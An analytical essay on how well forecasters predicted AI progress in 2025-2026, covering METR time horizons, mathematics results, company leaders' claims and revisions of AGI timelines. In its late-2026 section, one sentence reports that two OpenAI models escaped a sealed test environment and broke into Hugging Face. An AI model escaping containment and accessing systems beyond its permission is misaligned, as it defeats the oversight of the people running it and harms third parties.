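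In spring 2026, LEAP asked forecasters to predict the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The longest so far was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours over the remaining eight months implies a doubling time of about seven months, the long-run pace METR had published a year earlier. By then, METR estimated a doubling time of about four months for the period since 2023. At that pace, the 80% horizon would reach about six hours by the end of the year if it grew as fast as the 50% horizon.

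Todd predicted six hours. METR published Mythos's horizon of just over three hours before the survey closed, so the public's forecast was already too low. The other two forecasts could still turn out right, though they implied little further progress that year.

The panel's longer-range forecasts imply an even slower pace. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. Superforecasters expected eight hours by 2028 and the public by 2037. Together, the experts' shorter-range and longer-range forecasts imply that the horizon would grow 2.3-fold in eight months and then take about four years to grow another 2.4-fold. Some experts may have expected a sharp slowdown, but people may also answer differently when asked how much AI will improve by a given date than when asked when it will reach a given level.

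The panel was closer on AI use at work. Most members expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual share was 5.7%.

### Famous mathematics problems

Forecasters made one of their largest errors in predicting AI's progress in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Todd reports that the median answer was about 2054.

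On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, Understanding AI reported that month. The hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, dates from 1859 and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. AI also seems to have solved another of them in September, according to Todd, though formal validation of that result could take several years. The researchers had expected a wait of about 30 years, but it took less than two.

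The researchers' median forecast was 2054, but they may still have thought 2026 possible. If the chance were the same every year, a 50% chance within 30 years would imply about a 4.5% chance within the first two, which is when it happened. The median alone doesn't show how individual researchers spread their probabilities.

Other groups also underestimated the pace of progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert in LEAP's 2025 survey gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance that this would happen by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict the progress in mathematics. When Schmidt made the forecast in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

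In *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, clearthis and Caracoa asked whether this would happen before July 2025. The 73 forecasters put the chance at 1%, and it didn't happen. Less than 17 months later, an AI system had solved one. The forecasters were right to be sceptical over the shorter period, but anyone who took their forecast as evidence that such a proof was decades away would have been badly wrong.

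### Who came closest

In October 2026, Todd compared several groups' forecasts over the previous 18 months and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what these leaders predicted for the next six months usually took six to 18 months.

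That is useful for long-term planning but not much help over half a year. A year's delay in a capability matters little to a company deciding what to build by 2029, but a customer who subscribes today because the chief executive promised a capability by summer may have to wait three times as long as expected.

Company leaders look worse under a stricter count. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent public predictions by September 2026, and only the one about a gold medal at the mathematics olympiad came true. Company leaders made three of the four failed predictions: that by the end of 2025 AI would write 90% of code, surpass any human in intelligence, and join the workforce as agents.

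But the site chooses the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than average. Under pass-or-fail grading, a forecast that comes true three months late also gets the same grade as one that never does. If Todd's rule is right, many predictions that missed their deadline would have come true within another year.

Todd doubted that the faster pace would last, misread gains at low scores, and gave too little weight to the possibility that progress would speed up further. Other forecasters may have erred for different reasons. Many of AI Digest's participants, for example, expected the fast pace to continue and still mispredicted revenue.

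The comparison has weaknesses. Todd selected the questions and graded the answers, including Todd's own. The groups didn't all answer the same questions, and a company leader's remark in an interview is much less precise than a numerical forecast. Of Todd's five formal forecasts, three were within the stated range and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred. One of those three, $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026, may still turn out too high.

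Superforecasters also don't always expect less progress than experts. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the two LEAP groups usually gave similar answers in 2025, with experts expecting more progress when they differed. By spring 2026, superforecasters' forecasts of METR's time horizon were slightly higher than experts'. A ranking of the two groups based on forecasts from 2022 or 2025 may therefore be out of date.

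People who expected faster long-run progress weren't more accurate over one year. In AI Digest's survey, participants who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected such machines later. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of the project's staff, a group known for expecting very fast progress, finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. They forecast Cybench well but overestimated progress on either SWE-bench Verified or RE-Bench. Ajeya Cotra, who came third, was also somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too cautious about revenue, according to Cotra's blog Planned Obsolescence.

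When people answered also affected these rankings. Daniel Kokotajlo finished 41st overall but eighth among the 138 people who answered before OpenAI announced o3. The other 275 had seen an important result that the early group had to guess.

### How much the scores can establish

Hundreds of people took part in these exercises, but only a few of the questions they answered have outcomes so far. Adding more forecasters improves the estimate of what people expected without adding tests of whether they were right, because a single fast year for AI can make everyone's forecasts too low at once.

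The benchmarks also tend to rise together. If the errors on *n* questions have an average correlation *ρ* and similar size, their average is only as informative as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent questions. With five benchmarks and a correlation of 0.7, which is only an illustration, that is 1.3. AI Digest's five good benchmark forecasts could then be little more than one good guess about the pace of progress in 2025. The exercises also overlap. AI Digest and LEAP both asked about FrontierMath, and the olympiad gold medal counts in both the 2022 tournament and AI Forecast Ledger's record.

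People who choose to forecast AI are also unusual. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many who are optimistic about the field. That would make the 2054 estimate more striking, since even optimistic respondents expected far slower progress than occurred. The review also finds that similar questions can get substantially different answers when they are worded differently.

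Readers can misunderstand a forecast's wording even when the forecasters don't. When the Forecasting Research Institute launched LEAP, it reported that experts gave a 28% chance to a scenario of slow AI progress. A comment on *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that the panel had judged which of three scenarios would best match reality, so 28% was the chance that the slow scenario would be the closest match, not the chance that it would happen. Reality could be closest to that scenario and still differ from it in important ways. The institute agreed to correct its statement.

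Some predictions also leave a lot to the grader's judgment. The State of AI Report (2026), whose authors grade their own yearly predictions, marked as correct a prediction that a Chinese laboratory would overtake its American rivals on a major leaderboard, because the Chinese model Kimi K3 had taken first place on a ranking for web development. That fits the wording, but a reader might have expected a lead across many kinds of task.

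Forecasters seem to do better on benchmarks than on AI's wider effects, though the record on effects is short. Benchmarks have clear scores and past data to extend, while good data on how AI changes work or politics is much scarcer. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) finds the same difference in Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*. The essay's technical forecasts, including that chatbots would become agents, mostly held up, but its political and cultural ones mostly didn't. Nardo expects AI forecasts to become less accurate as politics and the economy have more influence on what happens.

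Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly predicted that AI would not yet have had a large effect on economic output or employment. A person could therefore have been far too cautious about mathematics and revenue but still right that most of the economy would carry on as before.

Asking more questions over shorter periods would be a better test than adding more forecasters. AI models could help by answering many questions cheaply. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. But superforecasters were among the least accurate groups on AI progress, so researchers would have to test the models on that subject separately. AI Digest's 2026 survey, which closed on January 25, asked about benchmarks, revenue, productivity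 and public opinion, and will provide another set of scores after the year ends.

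## How opinion about the pace changed from one half-year to the next

Most people in those surveys answered only once, so their scores don't show whether they changed their minds at the right times, but a few forecasters have published their views every few months. In January 2025, *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was as likely as not to arrive by some time in 2027. A year later, he had moved that date to the end of 2030. By November 2026, he and his co-authors were warning about 2027 again.

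AGI here means AI that can match the best human experts in almost every kind of mental work, a much more distant target than the next half-year's agents. But Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland revised their AGI dates in response to the same launches, charts and trials that shaped wider opinion about the pace, and they recorded many of their reasons.

### Early 2025: promises of working agents

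On January 6, 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "in 2025, we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'", according to HR Grapevine's *OpenAI CEO* (2025). That month, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was about to release Operator and that Nvidia's Jensen Huang was calling agents "the new digital workforce". By June, Altman was saying that agents could already do the work of entry-level employees, according to another Fortune article (2025).

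On March 10, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted more specifically that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. According to the transcript, Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he based his wider optimism on exponential growth in models' abilities rather than on a product. Models could barely write a coherent paragraph in 2019, and he was 70% or 80% confident that the same growth would make them as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in another two to four years.

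In February, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast from 2027 to 2028. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* quotes his main reason, an argument by Lifland and a colleague for allowing extra time between AI saturating research benchmarks and doing the real work. He added that an apparent slowdown in pretraining, the initial stage of training a model, had probably shaped his intuitions.

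The measurements gave some support to both sides, since agents were improving quickly but were not yet much use to most companies. The longest time horizon METR had measured roughly doubled between February and April, from about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to two for o3. But the developers in METR's trial were taking 19% longer when they could use AI, and Operator failed at some ordinary errands more often than it succeeded.

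Short-range predictions from around this time did badly. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor graded 12 predictions about that year. Nine overestimated progress, one underestimated it, one was partly right, and only one, from the sceptic Gary Marcus, was marked correct. Taylor warns that people who make notable short-range predictions tend to expect impressive progress. One of the failed predictions gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. Another company's model solved one 11 months after that deadline.

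### Late 2025: GPT-5 and the "hype correction"

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, and by December MIT Technology Review was publishing a package of articles called "Hype Correction". The magazine said it coined the term for "the resetting of expectations around this technology" (Online Journalism Awards, *Hype Correction*). JL (2025), a blogger who reposted Will Heaven's article from the magazine, wrote that thoughtful technologists and investors felt relieved because reality "was never going to match the hype".

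Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave a more precise reason for lowering expectations in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). Greenblatt had thought it quite plausible that progress in 2025 would be unusually fast. When it wasn't, Greenblatt thought AI was less likely to fully automate its own research before 2028, even though progress had not slowed. Greenblatt acknowledged that a steady trend is easier to trust, which could make full automation by 2033 more likely, but considered this argument weaker.

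METR's figures at the time fit this account. GPT-5 had a horizon of 137 minutes, compared with 94 for o3 less than four months earlier. That implies a doubling time of just under seven months, almost exactly the long-run pace, so only people who had expected a speed-up had reason to be disappointed.

Later measurements made the same half-year look much faster. On METR's revised tasks, GPT-5's horizon was 214 minutes and o3's was 121, which shortens the doubling time between them to four and a half months. By the end of the year, GPT-5.2 had reached 394 minutes, 3.3 times o3's figure. The horizon kept doubling about every four and a half months during the "hype correction", which is faster than the long-run pace but slower than METR's November 2026 estimate of 3.6 months. A forum user, sorenj, wrote that the second half of 2025 had felt slower than *AI 2027* predicted, although METR's measurements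 were still close to its forecast.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their scenario's predictions for 2025. They divided the actual speed of progress on each measure by the speed they had predicted, so a score of 100% meant that progress was on schedule. They put the overall score at about 65%. In July, they raised it to about 75% based on a preliminary analysis of newer data.

Lifland and Kokotajlo got a total of 65% by averaging over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions, which they consider a worse method, would have given 75% from the start, so the choice of method affects the total as much as the later revision did.

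Predictions about single measures were also hard to grade. METR's 80% horizon grew at 104% of the pace predicted by a central trajectory from the scenario's 2025 model, but at only 66% of the pace predicted by the scenario's originally published curve, which contained an error. The same data can make the scenario look accurate or much too fast, depending on which prediction is used.

The scenario's forecast for mid-2025 was a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, and the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. The scenario also described agents in mid-2025 as "impressive in theory (and in cherry-picked examples)" but unreliable in practice, which matches the tests of Operator and Devin.

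A score of 65% means events take about one and a half times as long as predicted. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. This transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 at 65% of the pace, and from about August 2027 to December 2028 at 75%. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected the transition to take longer than that, because they thought growth in computing power and staff would slow.

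### Early 2026: the coding agents

Opinion began to turn again around the new year, when programmers described what coding agents were doing for them. In December 2025, Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's Claude Code, wrote that it had produced every line of the 259 sets of code changes he had submitted in the previous 30 days (quoted in Willison, 2025). A year earlier, Claude had struggled to write simple commands. In January, Nolan (2026) reported similar statements in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*.

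These users were unusually skilled, and some were describing their own company's product, but use was growing elsewhere too. Anthropic reported that on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, the proportion of projects showing activity by coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025.

In January, Cotra forecast a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year. The longest horizon was then 4.8 hours, and she estimated that the long-run trend would take it to slightly under 20. She raised this to 24 in case progress had sped up. Later that month, METR published the faster doubling times of 131 and 89 days for recent years, which give about 40 and 110 hours from the same starting point. Her forecast was reasonable for someone who put most weight on the long-run trend, but she adjusted it only slightly towards the newer one.

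By March, after METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra's guess was over 100 hours. She also relied on other evidence. Of 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time, and four reliably. Agents had also written a web browser and a compiler (a program that translates code into a form that computers can run). Both had flaws, but such projects would take a person weeks or months.

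METR's later estimate of a 3.6-month doubling time lends some support to the new guess. Growth at that pace from 12 hours in February gives about 95 hours by the end of December, while starting from Opus 4.5 gives about 67 hours. The faster trend therefore justifies most of the increase in Cotra's forecast, but some of it depends on the jump between two models released less than three months apart.

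The same January post on Planned Obsolescence made ten predictions about particular tasks, each at about 80% confidence. One was that AI wouldn't write, from scratch, a paper fit for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science in 2026. Hundreds of open problems had been solved by October, so that prediction looks too cautious. But at 80% confidence, Cotra expected about two of the ten to be wrong.

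In April, Kokotajlo and Lifland also shortened their timelines. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives their new median dates for the arrival of an "automated coder", AI good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had shortened their estimates of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5.

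Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes about 1.6 doublings, or just over six months at his new doubling time. So very roughly a third of his revision came from his impression of that one model.

Greenblatt also came to expect faster progress, and Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a mistake Greenblatt had made earlier. Greenblatt had expected AI's horizon on software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but it seemed to be about 20 times as long. In 2025, Greenblatt had also predicted that horizons would double about every 170 days for the next two years. METR's November 2026 estimate of the doubling time was about 110 days.

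*METR Time Horizons*, an early-2026 post, put growth at tenfold a year but argued that this faster pace would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of the computing budget. Tenfold a year is a doubling time of 110 days, so METR's November estimate shows no slowdown yet. By May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark considered Cotra's 100 hours a reasonable expectation. In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) argued that many of the tasks AI researchers do, such as cleaning data and launching experiments, take a few hours and were already within reach of current systems.

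### Late 2026: from "the singularity" to the November alarm

On July 25, 2026, Sam Altman said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity". Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney replied in *We are not 'in the singularity' with AI* (Mapping Ignorance, 2026) that the singularity requires machines that exceed human intelligence and repeatedly improve themselves. Today's models don't learn while running, so breaking into Hugging Face did not change the models that did it.

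That is a good objection to the literal claim, but a model can speed up AI progress without changing while it runs, by helping researchers build its successor. In November, METR's assessment of Anthropic suggested that this was happening on a large scale.

Cotra called the assessment the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Anthropic had written in the filing for its stock-market listing that it might soon meet this threshold, but Cotra thought it already had. She warned in her subtitle that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

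*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) revised the *AI 2027* forecasts five days after METR published. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029, meaning roughly that a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. According to the update, all the forecasters now thought such an AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave chances of 35% to 65% that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

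Using METR's assessment, they calculated that AI was making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. They could not settle on why the model was wrong.

Simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028 for the superhuman researcher, while the full model, restricted to runs that matched METR's estimate, gave February 2027. These methods share much of the same evidence, so the agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems.

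The 1.7 is also uncertain. It is close to 2^0.8, which would follow if AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in pace. METR's range for the overall speed-up is 1.3 to 3, and the same calculation gives about 1.2 and 2.4 at its ends. At 1.2, the case for such a large revision would be much weaker.

In November, Lifland and colleagues wrote that a speed-up of 1.7 put reality five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although in July they had estimated overall progress at only 75% of the scenario's pace. Both could be true, because the July figure averages many quantities, including benchmark scores and company finances, while the November figure covers only how much AI is speeding up AI research.

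### How the company leaders' claims turned out

Altman's January 2025 statement is hard to grade because he wrote only that the "first" agents "may" join the workforce, though he added that they might "materially change the output of companies". NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?* (2025) turned his statement into a prediction that agents "will" join.

Something like this did happen at Anthropic in 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the amount of code merged into the company's shared codebase per engineer was constant from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025. However, more code is not necessarily more useful work, and there was little sign of a comparable change across the economy. AI Forecast Ledger marks the prediction as missed, which is a fair judgment of the version most people heard but a harsh one of what Altman wrote.

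Amodei's prediction had a clear number and deadline, but he didn't say whose code he meant. If he meant all code, he was far off. Fortune (2026) reported in January that AI was writing about 20% to 40% of the code in most businesses other than Anthropic. The article also gave his deadline as six to nine months instead of three to six, which makes the miss look smaller.

If Amodei meant only Anthropic, his prediction was too early. In October 2025, he said it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then qualified this as "on many teams", not uniformly. In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Greenblatt estimated that AI wrote about 50% of merged code company-wide. By May 2026, Anthropic reported over 80%. According to Amplifying (2026), Anthropic's October filing put AI's share of internal code contributions at over 90% in September. If the May and September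 figures are comparable, AI's share reached 90% between 14 and 18 months after the prediction.

| Claim | Deadline | What happened | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, January 2025: the first agents "may" join the workforce | End of 2025 | Coding agents changed work at some software companies, with little effect on most others | None on a narrow reading, unfinished on a broad one |
| Altman, June 2025: agents can do entry-level work | Immediate | None of six models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee in late 2026 | At least 17 months |
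| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code, at Anthropic | September 2025 | About 50% in October 2025, over 80% in May 2026, over 90% in September 2026 | 8 to 12 months |
| The same claim, for all companies | September 2025 | 20% to 40% in most other businesses in January 2026 | Unfinished in January 2026 |
| Elon Musk, 2024: AI "probably" smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Mostly false, by Taylor's grading | Unfinished |

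Greenblatt's forecast was better than Amodei's, but probably also a little too early. In October 2025, Greenblatt guessed that reaching 90% would take nine to 15 months from the original prediction. Greenblatt claimed to have beaten Amodei by slightly more than one bit, which was a modest win on a single question, since it means giving the actual outcome slightly more than twice the probability that Amodei gave it.

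On another question, Greenblatt was the one who expected too little. Anthropic had predicted AI as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027, a deadline that has not yet passed. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt expected this prediction to be clearly false by mid-2027, and thought that by early 2027 AI might be making research engineering at the leading companies about twice as fast. Cotra's estimate for Anthropic in November 2026 was a tenfold speed-up of researchers' labour.

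Amodei also contradicted the exaggerated version of his record when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that progress had gone roughly as he expected, with "plus or minus a year or two here and there". An error of one or two years spans two to four six-month windows.

### What polls of the public measure

A poll that asks whether AI is moving too fast combines two opinions, one about how fast it is moving and one about how fast it should. Suppose one person expects agents to replace most office workers next year and welcomes it, while another expects little progress but dislikes AI in schools. The second person might answer "too fast" even though the first would not. If that answer became more common over six months, people might have come to expect more capable agents or become more worried about existing ones.

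The repeated polls Cotra uses in her forecasts have the same limitation. Gallup asks Americans each month to name the country's most important problem. In December 2025, about 1% named technology, and Cotra's median forecast for December 2026 was 2%, with a 20th-to-80th percentile range of 1% to 7%. Another poll found that optimists about AI outnumbered pessimists by 4.4 percentage points, with 24% unsure. Cotra expected little change, but her range extended from a 10-point lead for pessimists to an eight-point lead for optimists.

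Neither question measures what people think an agent will be able to do. Technology could stay at 1% because people expect little from AI, or because they expect a lot but worry more about prices. LEAP comes closer because it asks a panel of the public to predict numbers for specific dates, such as METR's longest horizon at the end of the year. To track opinion about the pace, a pollster could ask the same people every six months which of ten ordinary jobs an agent will do reliably by the next survey, then test agents on those jobs.

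### Whether opinion followed the evidence or the latest release

The forecasters moved their median dates for AGI later while the measured horizon was growing quickly, then earlier as the growth continued. The table compares those dates with the longest horizon among models released by the time of each forecast. The horizons are measured on METR's January 2026 tasks, except for the first figure, which is approximate.

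| Date | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Longest horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 2028 | 2032 | About 1 hour |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | 2.0 hours |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | 3.6 hours |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | 5.3 hours |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | 6.6 hours |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | 12 hours |

This doesn't prove that the forecasters were ignoring the evidence. They already expected the horizon to grow, so only growth faster or slower than expected should have changed their dates. And METR didn't publish the revised tasks until January 2026, so most of these figures weren't available in 2025.

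The forecasters often gave reasons other than a new AI model for revising their forecasts. Lifland's July 2025 revision followed corrections to the group's own forecasting model and METR's finding that AI had slowed developers down. The November 2025 revision came from early results of a new model for forecasting AI progress. In November 2026, the main cause was an investigation of one company's internal progress. The clearest response to a release came after Opus 4.6, when Kokotajlo lowered his requirement.

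News coverage made the changes look larger and simpler than they were. Several newspapers reported in late 2025 and early 2026 that the authors had delayed a confident prediction of 2027. But 2027 was the year they had considered most likely, and the newspapers compared it with a later median. The most likely year and the median can differ even within one forecast. If someone gives 2027 a 20% chance and spreads the other 80% evenly over the following 16 years, 2027 is the most likely year, but the median is in 2033.

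### Telling updating from overreaction

A good forecaster has to revise often when important evidence arrives often. The *AI 2027* authors emphasize this in the titles and subtitles of their posts, and in one they remind readers that they had promised to update in both directions. Small changes in belief can also cause large changes in a median. Suppose a forecaster gives a 45% chance that AGI arrives before 2030 and spreads the rest evenly over the following 20 years. The median is late 2031. If the 45% falls to 35%, the median moves to mid-2034, nearly three years later.

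Forecasters may have overreacted, because they moved their dates much later and then earlier again. Kokotajlo pushed his median date back by about three and a half years during 2025, then brought it forward by about a year and a half by April 2026, and again in November. If the evidence in late 2025 was weak enough for a few months of good results to outweigh it, perhaps it should not have moved the dates so far. When benchmark scores for 2025 came in below some forecasts, Epoch AI argued that forecasters as a whole should not revise their views much.

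The direction of successive revisions can help to separate the two explanations. If forecasters use all the evidence they have, they can't know which way they will move next, because any change they could foresee should already be in today's forecast. For a probability *p*, this means that

expected value of *p* next month = *p* today

A forecaster who says 60% but expects to say 70% next month should already be saying 70%. If one rise in the forecast is usually followed by another, the forecaster is reacting too slowly, and if a rise is usually followed by a fall, the forecaster is overreacting.

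A second test is how much the forecasts move in total. If a forecaster updates properly, the squared changes from the first forecast to the final outcome add up, on average, to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the first forecast. For a first forecast of 50%, that is 0.25. A forecaster who goes from 50% to 80%, 40%, 75%, 30% and finally 100%, when the event happens, has a total of about 1.07, more than four times as much. That could be bad luck on one question, but a forecaster who averages that total over many questions is changing their mind too much.

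Kokotajlo's record is too short to show whether he updates too slowly or overreacts. Leaving out updates that changed little, he moved his forecast dates later four times in a row between February 2025 and January 2026, then earlier twice. Of the five revisions after the first, four went in the same direction as the one before. If the directions were random, at least four of five would match about 19% of the time. There is weak evidence of slow updating in the runs and of overreaction in the reversal.

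Forecast arrival dates can also move later without any error by the forecaster. If AGI had the same chance of arriving every year, each year without it would move the median forecast one year later. That could explain about one of the three and a half years that Kokotajlo added during 2025. Probabilities for a fixed date, such as the chance of a 24-hour horizon by December 31, don't have this problem and would make a cleaner test.

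The most predictable errors so far are about revenue. Cotra expected the leading companies' annualised revenue to reach about $17 billion by the end of 2025, and it reached $30.5 billion, though an outdated starting figure probably explains part of the miss. In January 2026, she forecast a combined $110 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December, but OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion by July. By contrast, her benchmark forecasts for 2025 were somewhat too high, and her horizon forecast for 2026 soon looked too low. Two years is a small sample, but the revenue errors suggest that she updated too little.
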